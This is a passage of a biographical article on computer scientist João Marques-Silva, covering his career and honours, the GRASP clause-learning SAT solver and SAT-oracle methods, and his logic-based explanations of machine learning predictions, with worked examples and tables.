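# João Marques-Silva: from SAT solving to formal explainable AI

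## Education, posts and honours

João Marques-Silva is a Portuguese computer scientist who works on automated reasoning, the branch of computing that builds programs to draw logical conclusions. He is a research professor of ICREA, the Catalan Institution for Research and Advanced Studies, at the University of Lleida in Spain. He is known for two bodies of work. In the 1990s he and Karem Sakallah, his doctoral adviser at the University of Michigan, developed GRASP, a program for solving logic problems whose central technique modern solvers still use. Since about 2018 he has used programs of this kind to compute explanations of machine learning models' predictions that carry a logical guarantee. He has also become a public critic of SHAP and other widely used explanation methods. His papers appear under the names Marques da Silva, Marques Silva and Marques-Silva.

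### Basic notions

SAT, short for Boolean satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula is usually a list of clauses that must all hold, each an "or" of variables and negated variables. For example, the clauses "x or y", "not x or y" and "not y or z" all hold when y and z are true, whatever x is. Adding a fourth clause, "not z", makes the formula unsatisfiable, because z must be false, so y must be false, and the first two clauses then require x to be both true and false. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments, so checking them one by one is impractical when n is large. SAT is also NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions a computer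 can check quickly. Nobody has found one, and whether one exists is the open question of P versus NP.

A SAT solver is a program that finds a satisfying assignment or establishes that none exists. A simple solver uses backtracking search. It assigns values to variables one at a time and, when a clause fails, undoes the last choice and tries the opposite value. In the worst case it must visit all 2ⁿ combinations, and much of the progress in the field has come from finding ways to skip most of them. When a sound solver reports that no satisfying assignment exists, that result holds for every combination, including those it skipped. Marques-Silva's later work on explanation depends on such results. In *Computing with SAT Oracles*, Marques-Silva (2019) told a winter school that SAT solvers were an academic curiosity until the early 1990s. By the time Malik and Zhang (2009) reviewed the field,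 engineers could use them effectively in practical applications.

A classifier is a model that takes values for a set of features and assigns them to one of several classes. For a loan application, the features might be income, age and years in the current job, and the classes "approve" and "refuse". A person can read some classifiers directly, such as a decision tree with a handful of yes-or-no questions, but not a neural network with millions of parameters.

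Explainable AI (XAI) aims to help people understand why a model made a prediction. For example, a refused applicant may want to know which facts in the application led to the decision. In *Trustable Explainable AI*, the abstract of a conference talk, Marques-Silva (2026) objects that many XAI methods have no basis in symbolic reasoning, offer no guarantee of rigour and can produce wrong results. His alternative is formal XAI, also called logic-based XAI, which defines explanations in logic and uses a program to compute them with a guarantee of rigour.

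### Degrees and posts

Marques-Silva studied at Instituto Superior Técnico (IST), the engineering school of what was then the Technical University of Lisbon. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists an engineer's degree (1983–1988) and a master's (1988–1991), both in electrical and computer engineering. He then went to the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor on a Fulbright scholarship (1991–1994) and received his PhD there in 1995. A Portuguese state research board also supported him for part of that time.

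His thesis, *Search Algorithms for Satisfiability Problems in Combinational Switching Circuits* (1995), started from the chip industry's need to validate circuit designs before fabrication and test the chips afterwards. Several of the tasks involved, such as finding inputs that expose a faulty chip or checking that a circuit computes the right function, can be expressed as satisfiability (SAT) problems, so one good SAT algorithm could serve them all. Sakallah chaired the thesis committee. According to the acknowledgements, another member, John Hayes, had first interested Marques-Silva in testing. GRASP first appears in the thesis as the name of a set of circuit analysis tools.

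The list of posts in his CV begins in 2005, so the bylines of his papers are the best guide to where he worked in the ten years after Michigan. He went back to Lisbon. *GRASP* (Marques Silva and Sakallah, 1996), which presented the solver to the circuit-design community, lists his affiliations as Cadence European Laboratories and IST/INESC. Cadence makes software for designing chips, and INESC was a research institute in Lisbon. *Algorithms for Solving Boolean Satisfiability in Combinational Circuits* (Guerra e Silva, Silveira and Marques-Silva, 1999) lists the same affiliations for him. The author note to an article by Marques-Silva and Guerra e Silva (2003) describes him as a professor in the Information Systems and Computer Science Department of the Technical University of Lisbon. His exact rank in these years is less clear. IST made him a visiting associate professor in November 2005,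 just after he had left, which suggests that he had been an associate professor there before.

From March 1996 to December 2003 Marques-Silva co-coordinated a research contract in support of Cadence's European laboratories, worth €120,000 a year and €960,000 in all. Smaller contracts from IBM, Valiosys and TransEDA followed, for work on SAT and on model checking, the automatic verification of hardware and software designs. He was acting chief executive of iKnow, a Portuguese company, in 2003 and 2004. In February 2004 he obtained his habilitation, a post-doctoral qualification for senior academic posts, from the Technical University of Lisbon.

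In October 2005 he moved to the University of Southampton as a senior lecturer in its Dependable Systems and Software Engineering group, and he became a professor there in September 2007. In January 2009 he moved to a chair at University College Dublin (UCD) under the Stokes Professorship scheme of Science Foundation Ireland (SFI), the Irish state research funder.

He held the Dublin chair until August 2015. For most of that time he was also full professor of informatics engineering at IST, a post he held from September 2009 to December 2015. From October 2010 he also helped to run the Software Algorithms and Tools for Constraint Solving (SAT) research group at INESC-ID, an institute in Lisbon. He spent three months at Microsoft Research in Cambridge early in 2011. In the academic year 2014/15 he was active at both universities, directing research postgraduate studies in UCD's computer science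 school and winning a teaching award at IST.

In December 2015 he gave up this arrangement for a single full professorship at the Faculty of Science of the University of Lisbon. He joined LASIGE, a research unit there, where he co-founded and coordinated a research line on data and systems intelligence. He also coordinated the proposal for a master's degree in data science, which the faculty has offered since 2018/19, and taught a master's course in machine learning. He turned to XAI while in Lisbon, before taking the French post that most people now associate with that work. His first two papers on explainable models were about learning models that people can read (July 2018) and explaining the predictions of models that people cannot read (January 2019).

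That post was a research chair at the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute (ANITI), which he took up in September 2019. The chair was called DeepLever, for "Deep Learner Explanation and Verification", and he led a team of more than ten people. In October 2020 he became a *directeur de recherche* (senior researcher) at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, and worked at IRIT, a computer science laboratory in Toulouse. According to ICREA's *Marques Silva, Joao*, he stayed with the CNRS until March 2024. He then joined ICREA, which placed him in the Department of Computer Engineering and Digital Design at Lleida.

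He already had ties to Lleida through Jordi Planes, a longstanding co-author who had been his first postdoctoral researcher at Southampton, and he counted the university among his collaborators while he was still in France. His interests have also changed over his career. In ICREA's *Joao Marques Silva*, he gives artificial intelligence as his main field and the rigour of explanations as a key aspect of his work, and says he is still interested in building automated reasoners for hard computational problems.

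### Students, grants and citations

In a short CV from October 2023, Marques-Silva reported that he had supervised 16 PhD students, two of whom were still working on their doctorates, and 14 postdoctoral researchers. His longer CV from March lists 17 doctoral students, including some he co-supervised and three who did not finish.

António Morgado began as Marques-Silva's master's student in 2003, completed a PhD with him in 2010 and worked as his postdoc from 2011 to 2019. Alexey Ignatiev was a postdoc from February 2012 to September 2019, during which the research shifted from SAT to explanation, and he remained a co-author afterwards. In Toulouse the group included Yacine Izza, a postdoc from 2020 to 2022, and Xuanxiang Huang, a doctoral student from 2020. Ignatiev, Izza and Huang co-authored much of the work on formal explanations.

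The subjects of his grants shifted in the same way. At Southampton they funded work on verifying hardware and embedded systems. A British research council provided €312,000 for a project on model checking, and two European projects, VERTIGO and COCONUT, brought in €263,000 and €287,000. In Dublin his main grant was for BEACON ("Boolean-based decision and optimization procedures"), a project on reasoning with Boolean formulas, whatever they described. SFI paid €865,000 for it between April 2010 and September 2015. He was also a co-investigator in Lero, the Irish software research centre, with a share of €1.13 million, but his part ended in 2016 after he resigned from UCD.

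DeepLever was one of 24 chairs that ANITI awarded with money from a French state investment programme, and it funded work on explaining and verifying learned models. The size of the grant is unclear, because the figure of more than €100 million that Marques-Silva lists with the chair appears to be the total for the institute.

Google Scholar counted 15,256 citations of his work on 4 March 2023. His h-index was 59, meaning that 59 of his papers had at least 59 citations each, and it had reached 60 by October. These figures are more than three years old and will have risen since. They also combine his work on SAT solving with his much newer work on explanation, so they are a poor measure of how far other researchers have taken up the newer work. Between 2014 and March 2023 he published 33 papers in venues that CORE, an Australian-led ranking of computer science conferences, put in its top class,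 and another 40 in the class below.

### Honours

SFI awarded him the Stokes Professorship in September 2008, the first honour he lists from his years as an established researcher. In 2009 he shared the CAV Award, which the Computer-Aided Verification conference gives each year for fundamental contributions to its field. The seven recipients were Marques-Silva, Sakallah, Conor Madigan, Sharad Malik, Matthew Moskewicz, Lintao Zhang and Ying Zhao, who received it for "major advances in creating high-performance Boolean satisfiability solvers". Malik and Zhang also reviewed the field that year.

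INESC-ID named him its best researcher in October 2013. In January 2016 he became a Fellow of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, "for contributions to decision and optimization algorithms for propositional logic" (IEEE, *2016 Newly Elevated Fellows*). This citation is broader than the one for the CAV Award, covering his later work with solvers as well as GRASP itself. He was changing jobs around the time of the announcements, which give different affiliations. The IEEE's list places him at IST and INESC-ID, while the IEEE Computer Society (2015) places him at University College Dublin, where his chair had ended in August 2015. Both affiliations were out of date by January 2016.

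He became a Fellow of the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association (AAIA) in 2022. The European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI) made him a fellow in 2023, the first of his honours for which the stated reasons included his work on explanation. EurAI (2023) cited his widely read work on automated theorem proving and his use of theorem proving to explain the results of machine learning, a topic it considered fundamentally important. To mark the fellowship, he gave a seminar in Toulouse on 4 October 2023 titled "A Glimpse of Formal Explainable AI and Refutation of Some XAI Myths" (ANITI, 2023).

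The last honour of 2023 was the Automated Software Engineering (ASE) conference's Most Influential Paper award for 2009–2011. It went to Cordeiro, Fischer and Marques-Silva's *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software* (2009), which is about finding errors in the C programs that run inside devices. Marques-Silva was then co-supervising the first author, Lucas Cordeiro, as a doctoral student. The speaker's biography for Marques-Silva's 2026 talk on explainable AI lists no later award, and its most recent entry is still the EurAI fellowship.

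## SAT solving: clause learning, GRASP and solvers as components

### Backtracking before GRASP

When Marques-Silva started his doctorate, the best-known SAT solvers were variants of a procedure from the early 1960s. Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam published the first version in 1960. In 1962, Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland recast it as a backtracking search, now called DPLL after the four surnames.

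DPLL improves on simple backtracking by adding unit propagation. If every literal (a variable or its negation) in a clause is false except one that has no value yet, that one must be true. Setting it may leave another clause with only one unassigned literal, so a single decision can force a long chain of values, and the solver skips the combinations that contradict them. When every literal in a clause is false, DPLL still backtracks as a simple solver does.

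A DPLL solver does not work out why a clause failed, so it can repeat the same work many times. Marques-Silva and Janota (2013), in *CDCL SAT Solvers & SAT-Based Problem Solving*, give an example with five clauses. One is "x or y". The other four combine a or its negation with b or its negation in every possible way, so no values of a and b satisfy all four. A DPLL solver that starts with x and y reaches six contradictions, because it tries both values of a for each of the three assignments that make "x or y" true. If the search started with 20 irrelevant variables, the solver could refute the same four clauses about a million times.

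Other fields already had a remedy, which Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2008) trace in *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* to Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman. When their 1977 program for analysing electrical circuits reached a contradiction, it went back to the choices responsible instead of the most recent one. Researchers in constraint programming developed similar methods. David McAllester outlined such a procedure for logical formulas in 1980, but without experiments.

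### Clause learning step by step

A clause-learning solver keeps DPLL's loop of deciding and propagating, and adds an analysis of each contradiction. Suppose a large formula contains these three clauses:

- ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ x4
- ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ x6
- ¬x4 ∨ ¬x6

The solver sets x1, x2 and x3 to true, in that order, at decision levels 1, 2 and 3. The first two decisions force no other values. At level 3, the first clause forces x4 to be true and the second forces x6 to be true, so the third clause fails. The solver has stored each forced value together with the clause that forced it.

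The solver now works backwards from the failed clause. The clause failed because x4 and x6 were both true, and each was true because of x1 and x3. The decision on x2 played no part. So x1 and x3 cannot both be true, and the solver records this as a new clause, ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3.

Logicians call each step of this trace resolution. It merges two clauses that contain the same variable with opposite signs and drops that variable. Resolving ¬x4 ∨ ¬x6 with the first clause gives ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ ¬x6, and resolving that with the second gives ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3. Resolution produces only logical consequences of the clauses it starts from, so the new clause doesn't rule out any solutions. For the same reason, a solver that reports "unsatisfiable" can output its resolution steps as a proof for another program to check.

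A modern solver then jumps back to level 1, undoing x2 as well as x3. Because x1 is still true at that level, the new clause immediately forces x3 to be false, and the search continues. Whenever x1 is true later, the clause again rules out x3, whatever values the other variables have.

In this example, GRASP would instead have erased only level 3, kept x2 true and used the new clause to set x3 to false at that same level. It jumped back only if the opposite value failed too. Marques Silva and Sakallah's 1999 article works through an example in which both values of the latest variable fail at level 6. All the causes of the second failure lie at level 3 or earlier, so GRASP returns directly to level 3. GRASP limited its jumps partly because the work of undoing assignments grew with the total number of literals in the formula, a problem later solvers avoided.

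The same example shows another of GRASP's contributions, the use of "unique implication points". Making x1 true forces x2 and x3, these force x4, and x4 forces the two values that clash. Every route from the decision to the contradiction passes through x4, so x4 is a unique implication point. Tracing the contradiction back only as far as x4, rather than to x1, gives a clause with three literals instead of four. Shorter clauses rule out more combinations. Marques-Silva and colleagues attribute the success of such solvers on practical problems mainly to GRASP's use of the structure that propagation creates.

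### GRASP and its tests

Karem Sakallah came to SAT from chip design. He studied at the American University of Beirut and took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1981. He then led a group at Digital Equipment Corporation that developed analysis and simulation tools, and joined Michigan in 1988. He mainly researched computer-aided design, especially simulating circuits and verifying their timing. In 1994 he and Marques-Silva published techniques for pruning the search for inputs that let a signal travel along a given path through a circuit. Unique implication points came from a similar idea in circuit testing.

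They described the general solver in a Michigan technical report in April 1996 and at a conference on computer-aided design that November. They published a longer journal article in May 1999. GRASP stands for "Generic seaRch Algorithm for the Satisfiability Problem".

The report compares GRASP with TEGUS, a program for generating circuit tests, and POSIT, a then-recent DPLL solver. Marques Silva and Sakallah ran all three on a Sun workstation with 64 megabytes of memory and stopped any run after 10,000 seconds. In one set of problems, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, the task was to find inputs that would reveal faults in circuits. The other set came from a solver challenge organised by DIMACS, a research centre in New Jersey, and contained problems from many sources.

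| Problems | Number | GRASP solved | TEGUS solved | POSIT solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit faults, all | 325 | 325 | 187 | 240 |
| Circuit faults, class BF-1355 | 149 | 149 | 53 | 64 |
| DIMACS, all | 240 | 220 | 203 | 198 |
| DIMACS, class AIM-200 | 24 | 24 | 23 | 13 |
| DIMACS, class DUBOIS | 13 | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| DIMACS, class II-16 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| DIMACS, class H (Hanoi) | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

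The differences in time were larger still. GRASP finished the 149 problems in BF-1355 in 126 seconds in total, while POSIT used about 11 days of computing time, most of it on the 85 it never solved. On one of these problems GRASP needed only 11 backtracks and a third of a second, while the other two solvers ran out of time. Long jumps were common on some problems. On the largest DUBOIS problem for which the report gives details, 639 of GRASP's 1,438 backtracks skipped at least one level, and the longest went back 67 levels.

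GRASP was not always the fastest. All three programs solved the ten problems in the PAR-16 class, but POSIT took 72 seconds and GRASP took 9,844. On problems where POSIT was faster, GRASP usually did a similar amount of searching but spent extra time analysing contradictions. The comparison with TEGUS needs care because TEGUS normally uses its knowledge of the circuit, and here it received only formulas. Marques Silva and Sakallah expected TEGUS to remain the better choice for easy faults and suggested reserving GRASP for the hard ones.

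GRASP did not keep every clause it learned, because in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the number of variables, and each extra clause slows propagation. When the two researchers varied the maximum length of the clauses GRASP kept, from 0 to 100 literals, higher limits reduced the number of backtracks, but beyond about 30 literals the running time rose again. They set the limit at 20 for the main tests. GRASP kept clauses over the limit only while they were immediately useful.

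The 1999 article extends the comparison to nine rival solvers. One of them, GSAT, used local search, starting from a full assignment and changing values to satisfy more clauses. It was the fastest program on one class of DIMACS problems, but programs of this kind cannot show that a formula is unsatisfiable, which is often necessary when checking a chip. The comparisons date from 1995 and 1996, and Marques Silva and Sakallah note that several rival solvers had improved since, partly by adopting ideas from GRASP.

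Industry took an interest early. Marques-Silva lists licences for GRASP to IBM in 1997 and 2000, and to TNI-Valiosys in 2001.

### Parallel work and Chaff

Roberto Bayardo, then at the University of Texas at Austin, and Robert Schrag arrived at clause learning differently, by adding methods from constraint satisfaction to the Davis-Putnam procedure. *Using CSP Look-Back Techniques to Solve Real-World SAT Instances* (Bayardo and Schrag, 1997) reports tests on large problems from planning, scheduling, and circuit diagnosis and synthesis. Their solver, relsat, kept learned clauses by relevance, dropping a clause once more than a set number of its literals were unassigned. Bayardo and Schrag found that, with these additions, the systematic search often did as well as local search or better.

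The handbook chapter by Marques-Silva and colleagues describes Bayardo and Schrag's work as later and independent. That is right for their 1997 paper, but they had already presented a paper on look-back techniques for SAT in August 1996, four months after the GRASP report and three months before the GRASP conference paper. Marques-Silva and Sakallah published first, but clause learning for SAT would probably have arrived around then without them.

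The solver Chaff (2001), by Sharad Malik and four colleagues, made the method practical at industrial scale. In *Boolean Satisfiability*, Malik describes its first major success, a processor verification problem with a million variables and four million clauses. Chaff solved it in three hours, making 1.5 million decisions and adding 200,000 clauses.

Chaff kept GRASP's clause learning but changed much of the rest of the solver. A clause with ten literals can force a value only after nine of them have become false, so Chaff watched just two literals in each clause and ignored changes to the others. The watched literals didn't need updating when the solver backtracked, which made jumping back fast enough for Chaff to do it after every contradiction. It recorded one clause each time, whereas GRASP might record several.

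Chaff also changed how the solver picks its next decision. In its tests, GRASP chose the value that satisfied the most clauses, which meant recounting them at every step. Chaff keeps a running score for each literal, raises it when the literal appears in a newly learned clause, and periodically divides all the scores by a constant. Chaff therefore tries literals from recent contradictions first, and Malik argues that this keeps the search in one region of the problem until that region is exhausted.

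GRASP's two authors and Chaff's five shared the 2009 CAV Award. *2009 CAV award announcement* (Bryant, Grumberg and Sifakis, 2010) cites both papers. Their contributions are fairly easy to separate, since clause learning as solvers now use it comes from GRASP and most of the speed came from Chaff. A later award from the Design Automation Conference (DAC) honoured the Chaff team alone. In *CDCL SAT Solving*, the abstract of a 2016 talk, Marques-Silva says the method became the de facto standard in the early 2000s, after Chaff rather than directly after GRASP.

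### The solver as an oracle

Fast SAT solvers let researchers tackle many useful problems beyond deciding whether a set of clauses can all hold. A program can solve these problems by calling a SAT solver many times, with a different formula each time. Computer scientists call a component used in this way an oracle. Marques-Silva worked on this approach with colleagues and students in Southampton, Dublin and Lisbon, and it made up much of his work between GRASP and his move into explanation.

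A formula of four clauses is enough to introduce the main questions:

- A: x
- B: ¬x
- C: ¬x ∨ y
- D: ¬y

A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a set of clauses that cannot all be true together, but can be once any one of them is removed. It therefore gives a reason why the formula is unsatisfiable, with no unnecessary clauses. This formula has two MUSes: {A, B}, which is a direct contradiction, and {A, C, D}, in which x forces y and D rules it out.

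A minimal correction subset (MCS) is a set of clauses whose removal allows the remaining clauses to be satisfied together, where putting any one of the removed clauses back would restore the contradiction. Removing A alone works, as does removing B and C, or B and D. Every MCS shares at least one clause with every MUS, since otherwise a contradiction would remain. A program that has found all the MCSes can therefore compute all the MUSes, and vice versa.

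Maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) is the problem of finding an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Here the maximum is three, reached by setting x and y to false, which leaves only A unsatisfied. The clauses that an optimal assignment leaves unsatisfied form an MCS of the smallest size. {B, C} is also an MCS, but it contains two clauses, so it does not give a MaxSAT solution.

The simplest way to find an MUS is to try leaving out each clause in turn. Without A, the solver finds that B, C and D can all hold, so A must stay. Without B, the remaining clauses still contradict one another, so B is removed. Removing either C or D as well would make the rest satisfiable, so both stay, leaving {A, C, D}. This takes four solver calls, one for each clause. Starting with C would have led to {A, B} instead. The method guarantees that every clause in the result is needed for the contradiction,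 but not that the result is the smallest possible.

One solver call per clause is too many for a large formula. Anton Belov, a postdoc with Marques-Silva from 2010 to 2014, worked with him on a shortcut called model rotation. When the program tests C in the example, the solver returns an assignment, x true and y false, that violates only C in the remaining set. Changing y to true gives an assignment that violates only D. This shows that D must stay, so the program doesn't need its fourth call. In 2012 the two published MUSer2, a tool for extracting MUSes.

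For MaxSAT, a program can give each clause a switch that allows it to be false, then use the solver to check whether all the clauses can hold with at most k switches on. In the example, this is impossible for k = 0 and possible for k = 1. Later algorithms add switches only to the clauses that the solver identifies as causing the contradiction. Marques-Silva published algorithms of this kind in 2008 with Jordi Planes and with Vasco Manquinho, his former doctoral student, who specialised in optimisation. António Morgado later became one of his main co-authors on the subject.

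Mikoláš Janota, a postdoc from 2011 to 2015, worked with Marques-Silva on formulas that contain "for all" as well as "there exists". Suppose the task is to find a value of x that makes a formula true for every value of y. One solver finds a candidate x, and another looks for a y that makes the formula false. If there is such a y, the program adds the requirement that x make the formula true for that y too, and the first solver tries again. The loop ends when the second solver finds no counterexample or the first finds no x that meets all the requirements. Both solvers handle only ordinary SAT problems, although the combined problem is, as far as anyone knows, harder than SAT.

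### Applications

Inês Lynce, who took her master's degree and doctorate under Marques-Silva, worked with him on a problem from genetics. People inherit two copies of most chromosomes, and a standard test shows which variants a person has at each site but not which variants are on the same copy. Someone with A and G at one site and C and T at another may carry AC and GT, or AT and GC. With n such sites there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possibilities, or 524,288 for 20 sites. One approach, called pure parsimony, is to find the smallest set of distinct copies, or haplotypes, that accounts for everyone tested. If a second person has only AC, two haplotypes are enough if the first person carries AC and GT, but three are needed if the first carries AT and GC, so pure parsimony favours AC and GT.

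This suits an oracle well, because a program can test whether a given number of haplotypes is enough and raise the number until the solver finds a solution. The method received a Portuguese patent in February 2006, and Marques-Silva lists papers on the problem up to 2011. But parsimony is an assumption about the population, so people may not actually carry the haplotypes in the solver's set, even though no smaller set fits the data.

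In 2009, Lucas Cordeiro, Bernd Fischer and Marques-Silva applied bounded model checking to embedded C programs in a paper that later won the ASE award. This method translates a program into a formula that describes its first k steps and states that an error, such as a read beyond the end of an array, occurs in one of them. An assignment that satisfies the formula gives inputs that trigger the error. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no input can trigger the error within k steps, but it may still occur later if the program can run for longer. They used SMT solvers, which combine SAT solving with rules for arithmetic and data structures, so they did not have to reduce every number to separate true-or-false variables.

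Sometimes a solver's own answer needs checking. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to settle an open question in mathematics, whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but impossible once 7,825 is included. The computer-generated proof of impossibility was about 200 terabytes, far too long for anyone to read. Luís Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp formally verified the result. They used the proof assistant Coq to confirm that the SAT formula expressed the mathematical question and to build a proof checker that was itself proved correct.

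PySAT, which Marques-Silva released in 2018 with Alexey Ignatiev and Morgado, made oracles much easier to use. Researchers usually write SAT solvers in C or C++, and each solver has its own interface. PySAT lets them call several solvers through one Python interface, so an algorithm like the clause-by-clause search for an MUS takes only a few lines. The three also built RC2, a MaxSAT solver, on the toolkit and described it in a 2019 article.

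## Abductive explanations: from unsatisfiable formulas to classifiers

### From readable models to explanations

In 2018, while in Lisbon, Marques-Silva worked with Alexey Ignatiev and with Nina Narodytska, a researcher at VMware Research in California, on using SAT solvers to learn small decision trees and decision sets. A decision set is a collection of if-then rules, such as "if income is high and debts are low, approve", so anyone can see which rule applied to a given case.

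The three researchers next looked for a way to explain the predictions of less readable models, such as neural networks, without replacing them. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) proposed a method for any model that can be written as constraints a solver can handle. They presented it in January 2019 at AAAI, a major AI conference, and most of Marques-Silva's later work builds on it.

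### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Suppose a lender's classifier uses three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has a steady income (x1), owns a home (x2) and has a guarantor (x3). It approves the loan exactly when x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3) is true, meaning that the applicant has a steady income and at least one of the other two. An applicant with all three, written (1,1,1), gets the loan.

An abductive explanation (AXp) answers "why this prediction?" It is a minimal set of features whose values alone guarantee the prediction, where minimal means that no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. Here {1,2} is an AXp, because anyone with an income and a home gets the loan, with or without a guarantor. The other AXp is {1,3}. A contrastive explanation (CXp) answers "why not a different prediction?" It is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if their values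 change and the rest stay fixed. Losing the income is enough for a refusal, so {1} is a CXp. Losing only the home or only the guarantor doesn't change the prediction, but losing both does, so {2,3} is the other CXp.

For the general definitions, let v be the input and κ(x) the class that the model assigns to any input x. Two conditions matter:

- A set X of features is sufficient if, for every input x that agrees with v on all the features in X, κ(x) = κ(v).
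- A set Y of features can change the prediction if there is some input x that agrees with v on all the features outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

An AXp is a set of features that is sufficient for the prediction and contains no smaller sufficient set. A CXp is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction, and it contains no smaller set with this property. Fixing the features in a sufficient set must guarantee the prediction for every combination of values of the other features, including combinations that never occurred in the training data. This condition is the source of formal XAI's guarantee and much of its difficulty.

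### Computing an explanation

The 2019 method starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. At each step a solver looks for an input that agrees with v on the features still in the set but belongs to another class. If there is none, the feature was unnecessary and the program drops it. In the loan example:

1. Without feature 1, the set is {2,3}. The solver finds (0,1,1), a refused applicant, so feature 1 stays.
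2. Without feature 2, the set is {1,3}. The solver finds no refused applicant, so feature 2 goes.
3. Without feature 3, the set is {1}. The solver finds (1,0,0), so feature 3 stays.

The result is {1,3}. Trying feature 3 first would have given {1,2}. One pass is enough because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. If the program could not drop feature 1 from the larger set, it cannot drop it from a smaller one later.

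The same loop finds an MUS, a minimal set of clauses that cannot all hold. Marques-Silva sets out the full correspondence in his 2026 talk. The program writes the model as clauses and adds the false statement that the applicant was refused. In the example, this gives two clauses that the program may not remove, ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 and ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3. The program then adds three removable clauses, x1, x2 and x3, one for each feature value. The five clauses together are unsatisfiable because the model approves this applicant.

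The clauses x1 and x2 contradict the first fixed clause, and x1 and x3 contradict the second. So the MUSes, counting only removable clauses, are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, the two AXps. Removing either {x1} or {x2, x3} makes the formula satisfiable. These are the MCSes, the minimal sets of clauses to remove, and they match the two CXps. Algorithms that Marques-Silva and others had developed for unsatisfiable formulas could therefore compute explanations with little change.

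AXps and CXps are related in the same way as MUSes and MCSes. The AXps of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa. A hitting set for a family of sets contains at least one member of each set. For example, the minimal hitting sets of {1,2} and {1,3} are {1} and {2,3}, whose own minimal hitting sets are {1,2} and {1,3}. Every AXp must share a feature with every CXp, because otherwise varying the CXp's features could change the prediction while the AXp's features, which guarantee the prediction, stayed fixed. Ignatiev, Narodytska, Nicholas Asher and Marques-Silva published this result in 2020, building on Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty systems. Programs use the result to list all the explanations of a prediction.

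### The first experiments

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on neural networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. Each hidden neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. The encoding uses a yes-or-no variable for each neuron to record which case applies, and expresses each case as linear constraints. With 20 neurons there are up to about a million combinations of cases, which may be why larger networks are hard for a solver.

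The data sets were tables with 9 to 32 features and 164 to 691 cases, and the networks were at least 92% accurate on each. On a laptop, the team compared an SMT solver with a solver for mixed integer linear programming (MILP), which handles linear constraints over whole and real numbers. The MILP solver usually had the lower average running time. The table gives the MILP solver's results for five data sets and compares the AXps from the deletion loop with the smallest possible ones.

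| Data set | Features | Average AXp size | Average time | Average smallest AXp | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 16 | 4.56 | 0.13 s | 3.46 | 0.25 s |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 0.20 s | 4.86 | 0.41 s |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 0.06 s | 9.39 | 2.89 s |
| Cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 0.32 s | 7.89 | 5.14 s |
| Backache | 32 | 19.28 | 0.85 s | not finished | over the limit |

The time limit was 30 minutes for all the cases in a data set. Finding a smallest AXp is harder and can take exponentially many solver calls, and the result was usually only a feature or two shorter than an ordinary AXp. Across the data sets, the ordinary AXps contained 60.5% of the features on average. Some contained all of them, so an applicant would learn only that every feature mattered.

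Images were much harder. The team trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons to tell two handwritten digits apart, using 784-pixel images from the MNIST collection. The MILP solver took 53 seconds on average to find an AXp, which contained about 500 pixels. The SMT solvers found none within an hour, and no solver found a smallest AXp.

The order of deletion also affected which AXp people would see. When the program tried deleting pixels from the top left to the bottom right, the AXp consisted mostly of pixels at the bottom of the picture. According to the paper, this is logically correct but may give no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. Trying the pixels far from the centre first gave more natural results. The guarantee applies to each AXp separately and doesn't determine which of the many possible AXps a person should see.

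### Priority and the name

Several months earlier, Shih, Choi and Darwiche in Los Angeles had published an equivalent definition in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018). They defined a "prime-implicant explanation" as a smallest set of features that makes all the others irrelevant to the decision. Their method first compiles the classifier into a decision diagram, a graph that leads from feature values to a yes or no. Questions about the classifier are then fast to answer, but the diagram can be exponentially large.

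Marques-Silva describes the two proposals as independent and their definitions as equivalent. The AAAI paper cites the earlier one, so Shih, Choi and Darwiche have priority for the definition. The Lisbon contribution was to use a solver directly on the model, which avoids compilation and works for many more kinds of model.

The AAAI paper also compares results on one voting record from the US House of Representatives. The smallest explanations for the Bayesian classifier contained 9 of 16 votes, while those for four neural networks contained between 3 and 5. These sizes are little help in comparing the two methods, because the methods were explaining different classifiers, and the smallest explanation for any one classifier has the same size whichever method finds it.

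The word "abductive" comes from logic-based abduction, as Marques-Silva explains in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023). In 2025 Faezeh Labbaf and colleagues questioned this connection in a paper on explaining neural networks. Marques-Silva called this a "disconcerting qualm" in his 2026 talk and responded by deriving the connection. An abduction problem has a background theory, a set of possible hypotheses and an observation. A solution is a subset of the hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, implies the observation. Marques-Silva takes the encoded model as the theory, the feature values as the hypotheses and the prediction as the observation. The hypotheses are always consistent with the theory, because the actual input makes them all true at once.

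The derivation is sound, so AXps meet the formal definition. But the name can mislead readers, because people often use "abduction" for inferring an unknown cause from its effects, whereas here the feature values are known from the start.

### The Toulouse group

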